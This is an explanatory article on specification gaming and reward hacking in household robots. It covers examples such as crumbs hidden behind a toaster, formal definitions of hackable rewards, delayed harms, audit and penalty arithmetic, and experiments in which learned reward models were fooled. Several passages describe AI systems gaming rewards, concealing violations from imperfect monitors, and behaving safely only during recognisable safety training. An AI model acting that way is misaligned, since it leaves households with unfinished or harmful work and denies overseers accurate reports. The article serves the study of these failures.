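# Specification gaming and reward hacking in household robots

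## What does it mean for a household robot to game its objective?

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets a task's stated objective without producing the intended outcome. A cleaning robot whose objective is "no visible crumbs" can meet it by pushing the crumbs behind the toaster. When the objective is a number that a training process increases, researchers call the behaviour reward hacking. It occurs wherever people optimise a measurable target, including in video games, software and robotics. Household robots are a difficult case because they work among food, furniture and children, and few people check their work.

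The evidence on the subject is uneven. Some comes from physical robots, some from simulations or plans that exist only as text, and some from mathematics. Much of it consists of hypothetical scenarios in which a robot misbehaves. Reports from actual homes are scarce, so it matters which kind of evidence supports a claim.

### A kitchen robot and its score

A household robot might clear and wipe a kitchen every evening. Its maker might score each cleaning on how many minutes it took, how many crumbs are still visible to the robot's camera at the end, and the owner's star rating in an app.

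The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its actions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a mapping from the current time step and state to a distribution over actions. In a current home robot, that mapping is usually a neural network. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase. For the kitchen robot, it might be ten points per star, minus one point per minute and two points per visible crumb. The *intended outcome* is what the household wants, which is a kitchen fit to cook in tomorrow, with nothing broken, and an owner who has good reason to be satisfied. No instrument measures that directly, so the maker uses *proxies*, which are measurable stand-ins such as minutes, visible crumbs and stars.

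In an invented example, a thorough clean takes 25 minutes, misses one crumb and earns four stars. It scores 13 points: 40 for the stars, minus 25 for the time and 2 for the crumb. Sweeping everything behind the toaster takes 15 minutes, leaves no crumb in view and earns the same four stars, so it scores 25. Training that compares the two scores will shift the policy towards sweeping crumbs behind the toaster. This can happen without the robot having any notion of cheating, as long as it swept crumbs there by accident once or twice early on and scored well for it.

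Even a competent maker can choose such a score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers pick a proxy because it leads to good behaviour in the settings they have in mind. In their example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, because her training grounds contain none, and the robot later drives straight through it. Similarly, if the maker of a kitchen robot tests it in a showroom with bare worktops, there is nothing to sweep crumbs behind, so a high score means a clean kitchen. In a home with a toaster, the robot can get the same score by sweeping the crumbs behind it.

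Designers also use proxies because the real objective can take too long to evaluate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose designer would really like to know how happy the user would be after a few hours of looking at the result in detail. Nobody can check that after every training run, so the designer checks instead whether the user seems happy on seeing the room, or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

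### The vacuum cleaner and the bleach

Household robots were among the standard examples of this problem long before laundry-folding robots were on sale. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which describes a vacuum cleaner scored on how much dust it picks up. The robot can score very well by repeatedly ejecting the dust and collecting it again, which leaves the floor no cleaner.

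Amodei and colleagues built much of their paper around a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it might make new ones. The robot might also cover a mess with something opaque, or stay out of sight when people are around so that they cannot point out more work. In a subtler example, a designer notices that the robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then pour the bleach down the drain. Bleach use did correlate with cleaning, but only as long as nothing was optimising it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

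The vacuum cleaner that spits out its dust and the office robot that empties its bottles into a sink are thought experiments. They show that a robot could easily maximize a plausible-looking score without doing anything useful, but not how often training will lead to this. Simpler physical robots have gamed their rewards in practice. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a Lego Mindstorms robot for staying on a marked path and expected it to drive forward along the bends. It learned instead to zigzag slowly backwards, covering the first straight stretch again and again, though this toy robot's task was much simpler than housework.

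### Gaming, side effects and incompetence

Many household robot failures don't involve gaming. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the process failed. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, had a good objective that was impractical to check often, or had the right objective but got a system that learned it badly.

- **Gaming.** The crumbs are behind the toaster. The score is high and the chore is not done.
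- **Side effect.** The worktop really is clean, but the robot used an abrasive pad and scratched it. The objective neither asked for scratches nor penalised them. The standard example in Amodei and colleagues is a vase that a robot knocks over because going around it takes longer.
- **Incompetence.** The robot drops a plate, or misses a grease stain because its camera cannot pick it out. The policy gains nothing by this. It is just not good enough yet.

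A single evening's video often can't show whether a robot is gaming its objective or is just clumsy, since either can leave crumbs behind the toaster. Unlike clumsiness, gaming becomes more frequent as training or selection pushes harder for a higher score.

To apply the test, a maker runs several versions of the same policy, from lightly to heavily optimised, on the same chores in the same kitchens. Someone then measures how often the failure occurs in each version, using a check that does not feed into the score, such as moving the toaster to look for crumbs. If the first version drops a plate on nine evenings in a hundred and the fifth on only one, the problem was incompetence, and training is correcting it. But if hidden crumbs go from two evenings in a hundred to thirty over the same versions while the score rises, that suggests gaming, because clumsiness should decrease with training.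 Formal definitions of reward hacking express the same idea as a conflict between how the proxy and the true reward rank policies.

This test can give either result for side effects. If the abrasive pad saves four minutes, scratches will become more common as training rewards speed, and the remedy, as with gaming, is to change the score. If the pad saves no time, the rate of scratches may not change. An unchanged rate can also mean incompetence at something the score does not measure, as with that grease stain, and more training on the same score will never fix it.

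The result can be misread in several ways. The chores have to stay fixed, because a later version that attempts harder ones may fail more often for that reason. Optimisation also includes more than training. A company that tries twenty versions and ships the one with the best ratings is optimising ratings, even if no version received a reward. A very clumsy robot may also be unable to game anything. Amodei and colleagues remark that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way, so the absence of gaming in today's slow robots is weak evidence about better ones.

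### How makers build and train home robots

As of late 2026, a typical home robot has two layers. A planner, usually a language model, turns an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps and tracks progress. Below it, a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a large pretrained model, and that the best results still require further training on task-specific data. The robot maker Figure, for example, connected its machines to OpenAI's models for planning. 1X's humanoid NEO pairs a language model for conversation with a separate movement policy that 1X trained on both human-operated and autonomous episodes, according to Humanoid Guide's directory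 entry *1X NEO*.

The American startup Sunday first collects training data for its wheeled robot, Memo, by sending volunteers a sensor glove that matches the robot's hand. The volunteers wear the glove while doing their own chores. Memo then practises on the company's test rigs and corrects its errors, as IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) describes.

A policy that only imitates demonstrations has no reward to exploit, but it can copy bad habits. The people who collect the demonstrations also have their own incentives, and *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may maximise the volume of their recordings at the expense of quality. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trying things and receiving a reward, directly creates pressure to game that reward. For chores, the reward is often just a success label,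 one for a finished task and zero for a failed one, which a person or a program assigns at the end of the attempt. The alternative is a learned visual reward, a model that scores the execution from the camera images and the instruction. Either way, the policy improves at whatever the label or the model measures. Sinha and colleagues observe that makers train most robot models for task performance and leave out how the behaviour looks to the people nearby.

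### What is in homes, and which figures makers publish

The largest set of results from homes came out a few days ago, on 4 December 2026, when the company Sunday reported on an autumn trial of its robot Memo in 20 households. Sunday had picked the households from its waiting list, and Memo had never seen the homes before. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo carried out 121 laundry-folding sessions and handled 1,860 garments, with no hardware failures and no extra training for each home. It needed no remote operator for 99.8% of the task time.

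That last figure is a share of time, not a success rate, so a robot could fold every shirt badly and still reach 99.8%. Sunday gave a success rate in July, when it claimed that Memo folded laundry correctly more than 99% of the time in unfamiliar homes. Its chief executive, Tony Zhao, complained then that viewers of robot videos never learn how many attempts came before the good one. Sunday proposed a reporting standard under which a company states which tasks its robot can do, in what surroundings, and with how much extra training or human help. That would make claims easier to compare, but it would not cover harm outside the task. Sunday lists hygiene among the priorities of its trial, and Memo's advertised skills include scraping plates and loading the dishwasher, but the headline numbers from the 20 homes concern laundry, operator time and hardware.

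1X sells NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, and in May planned to make its first deliveries to private customers at the end of 2026, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. NEO opens doors and fetches things on its own. For harder chores, the owner books a session in which a company employee with a virtual-reality headset controls the robot remotely, and each session becomes training data, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with the robot, an operator did practically everything, from loading forks into the dishwasher to folding a sweater, so a five-star rating for such a session would reflect the operator's performance.

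Two 2026 news reports on household robots in China describe slowness, hesitation and clumsy folding. This is incompetence, and neither report contains a case of gaming. Customers in Beijing and Shenzhen can hire a wheeled robot from the company X Square for three hours at about $22. Hu (2026), in *China’s X Square Launches Home Cleaning Robot Service in Beijing, Shenzhen*, ordered one and watched it take about six minutes to arrange four books. It did not sweep or mop. A supervisor mentioned more than 400 orders by late May, and AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China's living rooms* (2026) reported around 200 households in June. AFP also reported that GigaAI planned free trials of 100 humanoids in Wuhan homes in the autumn.

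Outside homes, makers mostly publish success rates and speeds. Rivière and Denain collected several of these figures. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, and DYNA Robotics reported that 99% of the towels it folded for commercial clients passed on quality. The DYNA figure is more informative than most because it counts acceptable towels. Even a good success rate can leave many errors. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. A *task success rate* is the share of attempts that end with the stated goal conditions met, so it reflects only the mistakes that leave those conditions unmet.

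The conditions for kitchens are loose. Rivière and Denain judged in February that no robot could clean a kitchen from start to finish, even though they only required it to be "not spotless, but visibly clean", with no visible debris on the cooking surfaces. That standard is reasonable for early robots, but it is almost word for word the proxy that the toaster trick satisfies. A worktop can also meet it after the robot has wiped it with a cloth last used on raw chicken.

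### Why a home is hard to measure

Factories have inspectors at the end of the line, but in a home the only regular inspector is the owner, who bought or hired the robot to avoid thinking about housework. Some owners do test their robots. Newsgd's *Chinese companies roll out human-robot home cleaning services* describes a Shenzhen customer who scattered rubbish around his living room and was pleased when the robot found the banana peel and chicken bones and put them in the bin. His test checked whether the robot could find visible rubbish, but not whether the chicken bones had left residue on the floor or the gripper.

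Ratings have two further problems. The X Square robot arrives with an engineer and a human cleaner, who does the difficult work. Utusan Malaysia's *X Square Robot and 58.com Launch China's First Home Cleaning Robot Service* (2026), a company announcement, invites customers to evaluate the service, but a score for the whole visit doesn't show whether the robot or the cleaner left the room clean. And the supervisor told Hu that most customers were interested in robots. They included people making videos and parents who wanted their children to see one at work, so their ratings may reflect how much they enjoyed the visit rather than how clean the room was.

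Privacy limits what a maker can check for itself. NEO's owners can declare rooms off limits and have the system blur people in the operator's view, and the operator connects only at the agreed time. Because of these sensible protections, the company sees little of what happens in the home between sessions. An outside body could set rules for measurement, but in June AFP found no recognised industry-wide safety standards for such robots.

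X Square's supervisor told Hu that data from clients' homes are worth more than data from factories because every home is different. That variety also makes a robot's score hard to interpret. Twelve minutes may be quick for a family kitchen but slow for a studio flat, and a worktop that looks tidy to one owner may be missing a spice rack that another wanted left out. A robot that averages 4.6 stars across a thousand households may be doing something harmful in the thirty that have a particular kind of worktop, with little effect on the average.

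The last difficulty is that harm can appear after the score is settled. Sinha and colleagues distinguish familiar physical hazards, such as collisions, from hazards that depend on what objects are and what people do with them, and note that the second kind tends to have a longer gap between the violation and the harm. Every score has an *evaluation window*, the period after an action during which its consequences can still change the score. For the kitchen robot, the window closes when the owner gives a star rating, perhaps ten minutes after the robot finishes. Crumbs left behind a toaster attract ants several days later. By then the rating is already in the training data, and the owner has no particular reason to connect the ants with the cleaning.

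## When does a better score mean a worse result?

In the toaster example, hiding the crumbs scored 25 points and a thorough clean scored 13, although the household would rather have the thorough clean. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of policies that a robot could follow. A policy's value, written J, is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy value and lowers the true value:

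J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The rewards are *unhackable* if no change of policy within the set improves the proxy while making the true result worse. The definition depends only on whether such a change exists. Skalse and colleagues left out how training moves from one policy to another because researchers understand the optimisation of deep neural networks poorly and its results vary a lot from run to run.

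### A cleaning robot and three rooms

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the household, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2. The designer ignores these differences and gives the robot one point per room. This is safe because any two rooms are worth at least 2.5, more than the best single room, so cleaning more rooms never leaves the household worse off.

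The same proxy fails if the kitchen is worth 3. The attic and bedroom together score 2 on the proxy, while the kitchen alone scores 1, but their combined true value is 2.5, less than the kitchen's 3.

| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value, kitchen worth 2 | True value, kitchen worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen only | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three | 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

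The designer could also leave a room out. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is still unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. Few kitchen scores would meet this condition. A score based on minutes and visible crumbs omits contamination, scratches and damage, any of which can easily matter more than a minute saved.

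A hackable proxy may still do no harm. The last row of the table has the highest proxy score and the highest true value, so a robot with time for all three rooms will clean all three. The reversal matters only if the robot has to choose, for example because its battery can last for the kitchen or the other two rooms, but not all three. Household robots usually have to choose, since they are slow and their scores often penalise time. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that cover only some of what matters. Optimising such a proxy can push the true value arbitrarily low if extra effort on any one feature brings less and less benefit and takes more and more away from the other features.

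### The main theorem and its conditions

A robot that does the same thing every evening has only eight options in the three-room house. Trained policies usually involve chance, which makes safe proxies much rarer. For example, when the kitchen is worth 2, one point per room is a safe proxy if the robot does the same thing every evening, but it is hackable if the robot can randomise. A robot that always cleans the attic, and on one evening in ten the bedroom as well, averages 1.1 on the proxy and 1.15 in true value. A robot that cleans only the kitchen averages less on the proxy, at 1, but more in true value, at 2.

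The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that contains an "open" region, meaning at least one policy together with every slight variation of it. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value.

The reason is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with these frequencies as its coordinates. Its value under a given reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so each reward is like a uniform slope across the space of policies. If two rewards slope in even slightly different directions, some small change to the policy raises its value under one and lowers it under the other. In an open region of that space, every small change is available, including that one.

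The theorem holds however the world responds to the robot's actions, but it assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best possible, or only policies that act almost without randomness. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot write a reward for a narrow task and expect it to be unhackable with respect to people's broader values. In a home, that would rule out a laundry reward guaranteed never to conflict with anything else the household cares about.

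The theorem establishes that a change in policy can raise the proxy score while making the true result worse, but not how likely training is to find such a change. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, this is much weaker than a proof that every household robot will cheat. Their definition counts a reversal of any size, so even a reversal of a thousandth of a point makes a pair of rewards hackable. It also counts reversals that training would never reach. A policy with a low proxy score and an excellent true result makes the pair hackable, but in their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

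Only experiments can show how likely a better score is to mean a worse result. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxy rewards for several simulated environments and found hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward rose with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A robot maker that stops checking after the first good months could miss such a collapse.

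The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, such as twenty finished versions of a company's software. For a finite list, there is always some unhackable proxy that expresses a preference without simply copying the true ranking. The company still has to find such a proxy, though, and with only twenty versions it may be easier to inspect the kitchens directly.

### Harm that arrives after the score is settled

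A common reason a proxy misranks two policies is that scoring stops too early. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for wiping a kitchen and loses 0.02 points per minute. Using a fresh cloth for each surface takes 20 minutes and scores 0.60. Using one cloth for everything takes 15 minutes and scores 0.70. Suppose also that the shared cloth spreads contamination that appears two days later, with an expected loss of 0.30 points. The true values are then 0.60 for fresh cloths and 0.40 for the shared cloth, but the robot's score was final before the contamination appeared. The numbers are invented, but the reversal does not depend on their exact size.

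A shortcut has an immediate gain g and an eventual loss c, and a share p of that loss appears within the evaluation window. Training favours the shortcut when g is greater than p × c, but the household is worse off when g is less than c. So any shortcut whose gain lies between p × c and c will improve the score and worsen the result. In the cloth example, g is 0.10 and c is 0.30, so the score favours the shared cloth unless at least a third of the loss appears within the window. If none of it does, every harmful shortcut that saves any time will raise the score.

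Over many rounds of training, this changes which faults a robot has. Another five-minute shortcut might also do 0.30 of harm to the household, but immediately, by leaving streaks that the camera can detect. Training would remove that shortcut, which scores 0.40, and keep the shared cloth, which scores 0.70 even though it is just as harmful. A well-trained robot's remaining faults will therefore tend to be ones that cause harm later, even if nobody rewarded delay.

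Keeping the window open for two days would help less than one might expect, because training methods usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each time step. With a factor of 0.999 per minute, a penalty that arrives after 2,880 minutes keeps about 6% of its weight. The 0.30 shrinks to less than 0.02, and the shared cloth still scores higher. The factor would have to be above roughly 0.9996 for the fresh cloths to score higher.

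A longer window also includes everything else that happens in the kitchen, and in two days a family may cook six meals and wipe the worktop several times. The expected harm of 0.30 may also be a one-in-a-hundred chance of an illness with a harm of 30, in which case 99 out of 100 shared-cloth cleanings would score 0.70 even with perfect records. Finding such harm takes statistics on many homes. The maker could instead deduct 0.30 whenever the robot uses one cloth on two surfaces, but someone or something would have to notice each time it did.

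### When skipping a step pays

Suppose a camera detects the shared cloth one time in ten, and the penalty is 0.50. The expected penalty is 0.05, so the shared cloth still scores 0.65 on average, against 0.60 for fresh cloths. In general, skipping a step raises the average score when the gain from skipping it exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. The maker could make the two options score equally on average by doubling either the detection rate to 20% or the penalty to 1.00.

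False alarms weaken the penalty further. If the camera flags the shared cloth 10% of the time but also flags fresh cloths 8% of the time, because the cloths look alike, only the difference of two percentage points discourages the shortcut. The penalty would then have to exceed 5 points, five times the reward for the whole job. If the camera flags both kinds of cloth equally often, no penalty will discourage the shortcut.

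Economists have long used this inequality to study crime. Gans and Holden's *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026) traces it to Gary Becker's 1968 work, which implied that inspections can be rare if the sanction is large enough. People's limited wealth restricts the size of the sanction, but a company that trains an AI agent sets the scale of the penalties itself and doesn't face that limit. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come. If the agent can erase the evidence, the designer has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from misbehaving, for instance by giving credit for stopping. For the kitchen robot, that could mean awarding 0.65 points for halting and reporting that it has run out of clean cloths. Many household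 shortcuts leave evidence that disappears by itself. For example, a worktop looks the same a few minutes after either kind of wipe.

Even where the evidence survives, a larger penalty may have little effect on what the robot learns. *TAP* (2026) shows this for GRPO, a training method that runs a group of attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose seven of eight attempts score about the same and the eighth receives a large penalty. After rescaling, the eighth scores about −2.6, whether the penalty was 10 points or 1,000. Groups in which no attempt is penalized still reward speed, however large the penalty is. If four of the eight attempts use a shared cloth and the camera catches one in ten, about two thirds of such groups will contain no detection. In the *TAP* experiments, most episodes in the risky setting still ended in a violation when the penalties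 were multiplied by four or eight, and the agent still rarely checked before acting. *TAP* proposes a method that focuses training on the worst outcomes instead of the average.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, December 2026) applies the inequality to agents that may get better at avoiding detection. Baum assumes that an agent earns rewards for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violations still increase the agent's total reward after penalties, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the designer wanted. More training can then make the agent less safe, because it gets better at evading the monitor. Baum adds that separate safety training may not be enough, since an agent that can distinguish it from task training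 can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

Baum's argument is about incentives and was motivated by a cyberattack by an AI model, so it doesn't estimate how often a kitchen robot would behave this way. It also holds only if violations bring a net gain. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reaches a more mixed result with a simple model, in which penalties can restore honest effort on tasks that a system is confident it can do. But when cheating and concealment take little effort, only near-certain detection deters hidden cheating on tasks the system identifies as impossible. On this model, a household robot would have the most incentive to fake chores it can't do, while a modest penalty might be enough for the rest.

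### Why a small average error is not enough

A robot maker can train a visual reward model instead of listing rules and penalties by hand, then compare the model's scores with careful human judgements on a set of recordings. A low average error suggests that the model generally scores the behaviour in those recordings well, but the robot's behaviour will change as it trains on the reward.

Suppose the test contains 1,000 recordings, scored from 0 to 1. In 998 of them, the robot cleans normally and the model's score is off by only 0.01. In the other two, the robot pushes the crumbs behind the toaster and the model overrates the result by 0.9. The average error is about 0.012, which looks excellent. But the two bad recordings may have the highest scores in the set, so a policy trained on this model will learn to imitate them. Once the robot hides the crumbs in nine cleanings out of ten, the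 same model has an average error of about 0.81.

More generally, if a behaviour makes up a share p of the test recordings, the model's average error on that behaviour can be as large as its overall average error divided by p. Here that limit is 0.012 divided by 0.002, or 6, but the error scale only goes up to 1, so the test result did not rule out any level of error on hidden crumbs. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 on a behaviour this rare, the maker would need an overall average below 0.0002, or a test set in which hidden crumbs make up a much larger share.

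Experiments on simpler systems show that learned rewards fail like this. Researchers normally judge a reward model by the agent trained alongside it, but McKinney, Duan and colleagues reused reward models to train new policies from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* reports failures in small tabular environments and in simulated continuous control. A robot maker would run the same risk if it used last year's visual reward to train this year's robot, which may make mistakes that the old one never made.

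*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small language model learning arithmetic. The model could copy a suggested answer that was right only 30% of the time, and training on a learned reward led it to copy too often. A common safeguard penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point. Making this penalty ten times larger slowed the decline in accuracy but did not stop it. Replacing 5% of the learned scores with verified ones did not help, and accuracy ended at 32%, close to what the model would get by always copying.

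Checking the same 5% of answers worked well when training gave the verified results their correct statistical weight. Three such methods finished with accuracies between 0.965 and 0.982. One of them used only the verified answers and no learned reward. The household equivalent would be to move the toaster to check after one cleaning in twenty and use that result to represent the other nineteen as well. However, arithmetic answers are much easier to verify than kitchens, and the experiment also used 4,096 verified labels to build the learned reward.

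Skalse and colleagues argue on formal grounds that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that nobody can safely optimise them. They recommend using such rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and validating the policy itself before using it elsewhere. The warning depends on their strict definition, but the advice is sensible even if hacking is rare.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

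All of this assumes that the robot takes its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which the robot instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the environment they had in mind. Because the designer chose the reward to work well in that environment, it is weak evidence of what they would want in situations that never came up there.

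The inference has several steps. The robot starts with a range of candidate true rewards and a prior probability for each. It works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and then how good that behaviour would be under each candidate. Candidates under which the behaviour would be good become more probable:

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

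Here w is a candidate reward, a list of weights on features such as minutes or crumbs. φ is the average amount of each feature in the behaviour that the written reward produces during training, so w·φ is the value of that behaviour under the candidate. β is how competent the robot assumes the designer is. Z(w) keeps a candidate from being favoured merely because it would rate every behaviour highly. Calculating Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One version treats the behaviour as if the robot had watched β expert demonstrations of it.

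In the toaster example, the showroom had bare worktops, so no crumbs could end up hidden. One candidate reward might have no penalty for hidden crumbs, while another might deduct two points for each, the same as for visible ones. Both give the showroom behaviour the same value, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other, and if they started equally probable, they remain so. In a home with a toaster, a thorough clean scores 13 under both candidates, but sweeping ten crumbs behind the toaster scores 25 under the first and 5 under the second.

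Uncertainty about the reward is not enough to make the robot clean properly, because sweeping averages 15 across the two candidate rewards and the thorough clean averages 13. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk-averse planning, in which the robot judges each plan by its lowest score under either candidate reward. Sweeping then scores 5 and the thorough clean 13, so the robot cleans thoroughly.

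"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid called Lavaland, based on the example of the engineer who forgot about lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, and the experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. In one version, the written reward omitted lava. Another version imitated reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed during training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava, while the inverse-reward robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

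Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that hit lava in both versions. It also helped in a harder test, in which the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. Results in that test were good when the designer built the reward directly from those numbers, but much worse for all the methods when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

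Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. A risk-averse robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and in a home, where nearly everything is slightly unfamiliar, it might do very little. They suggest having it ask the designer questions instead. The method also requires explicit planning, which is slow in complex environments, and it can't recover a true reward that is missing from its list of candidates. If the robot's model of the world has no feature for crumbs behind a toaster, inference can't produce a reward for cleaning them up.

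Delayed harm is a harder case, because its cause may have been present during training. Suppose the maker's test kitchen had several surfaces and plenty of cloths, and the maker still wrote the reward that leads to a shared cloth. By the logic of inverse reward design, a competent designer who cared about contamination would have written a different reward. Suppose also that the only alternative was a reward that leads to fresh cloths, that β is 10, and that the robot starts with even odds on whether the delayed cost of 0.30 exists. After reading the written reward, the robot will put the odds at about six to one that the household doesn't mind the shared cloth. In fact, the maker chose that reward because it stopped watching after ten minutes and missed the harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hoped to develop models of designers who make systematic mistakes, and a robot would need such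 a model, with this mistake included, to draw the right conclusion from its reward.

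## Can robot training raise task success and a hidden failure together?

Training can raise both task success and a hidden failure. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that scored each attempt from camera images. Training increased both the arm's success rate and the rate at which it pulled open the upper drawer instead, by about the same number of percentage points. When the reward came from a direct measurement of the middle drawer, success rose and the wrong-drawer failures barely changed.

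Luo and colleagues call this a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name, and the requested task fails. A home robot could, for example, empty the wrong drawer or wash the wrong jumper. Researchers normally run two checks before they trust a reward model, and the reward model in this experiment passed both.

### How a model learns to score a robot

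A success label at the end of an attempt provides little information for training. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label doesn't show whether a particular movement advanced the task, made no difference or undid earlier progress. Someone also has to watch the attempt and assign the label. Researchers therefore train vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to score recordings of robots.

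Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, needed examples of failure, but most public robot recordings are demonstrations, and nearly all of them succeed. They therefore made failures out of successes. They changed a video's instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. Together with robot trials that people had scored, this gave them 45,072 training examples, each with a score from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (the final state meets every requirement). They used these examples to fine-tune an existing open model, Qwen3-VL, in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

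Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the model in *Robometer* on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. At each frame, the model estimates how far the task has progressed and how likely it is to be complete. During training it also had to pick which of two recordings showed the task done better, so the researchers could use failed attempts that nobody had scored. Some pairs included a recording of a robot doing a different task, with a progress target of zero, to teach the model that doing the wrong task well should get no credit. In other pairs, part of a successful recording ran backwards.

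During reinforcement learning, such a model scores every attempt and can also determine when an attempt has succeeded and should end. This removes most of the human work, so there may be nobody watching when the model makes a mistake.

### The two usual checks

The first check is accuracy on recordings, meaning whether the reward model scores successes higher than failures. Lee and colleagues had good reason to rely on it, because in three simulated tasks, reward models with smaller errors on held-out recordings produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Their 8-billion-parameter model had the smallest average error of the 22 models they compared, at 0.665 points on the five-point scale.

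The other check is whether the robot improves at the task during training. With RoboReward supplying the reward, a physical arm's success rate at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person supplied the reward. Its success rate at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% with a person. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

The checks do catch bad rewards. In a nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a general-purpose vision-language model often signaled success before the robot had finished. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task, and the success rate would have shown this.

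Liang and colleagues found a less obvious problem in RoboReward when they trained an arm to take a bowl out of a cluttered dish rack and put it on the table. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm handled something other than the bowl. Of the attempts it counted as successes during training, 45 were failures and only 6 were real successes. Robometer, another reward model, counted 18 attempts as successes, and all of them were real. Even with RoboReward's errors, the arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55%. It reached 85% with Robometer, but a developer with no other model to compare would probably have been satisfied with 55%.

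In a two-step task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward often gave the full score when the corn was dropped near the pot, and success stayed at 20% with RoboReward, compared with 70% with Robometer. This time, the success rate revealed the problem. Based on these results, Robometer seemed to fix wrong-object errors, and it was the main model Luo and colleagues tested next.

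### The drawer experiment

The simulated cabinet's upper drawer started partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open, and as a wrong-object failure if the task failed and the upper drawer opened more than 20 mm further. Luo and colleagues took these measurements from the simulator's record of the drawers, while the reward model received only eight camera frames and the instruction.

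The researchers started with a diffusion policy, a type of neural network that produces movements by gradually refining random noise. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. It usually achieved little in the remaining attempts.

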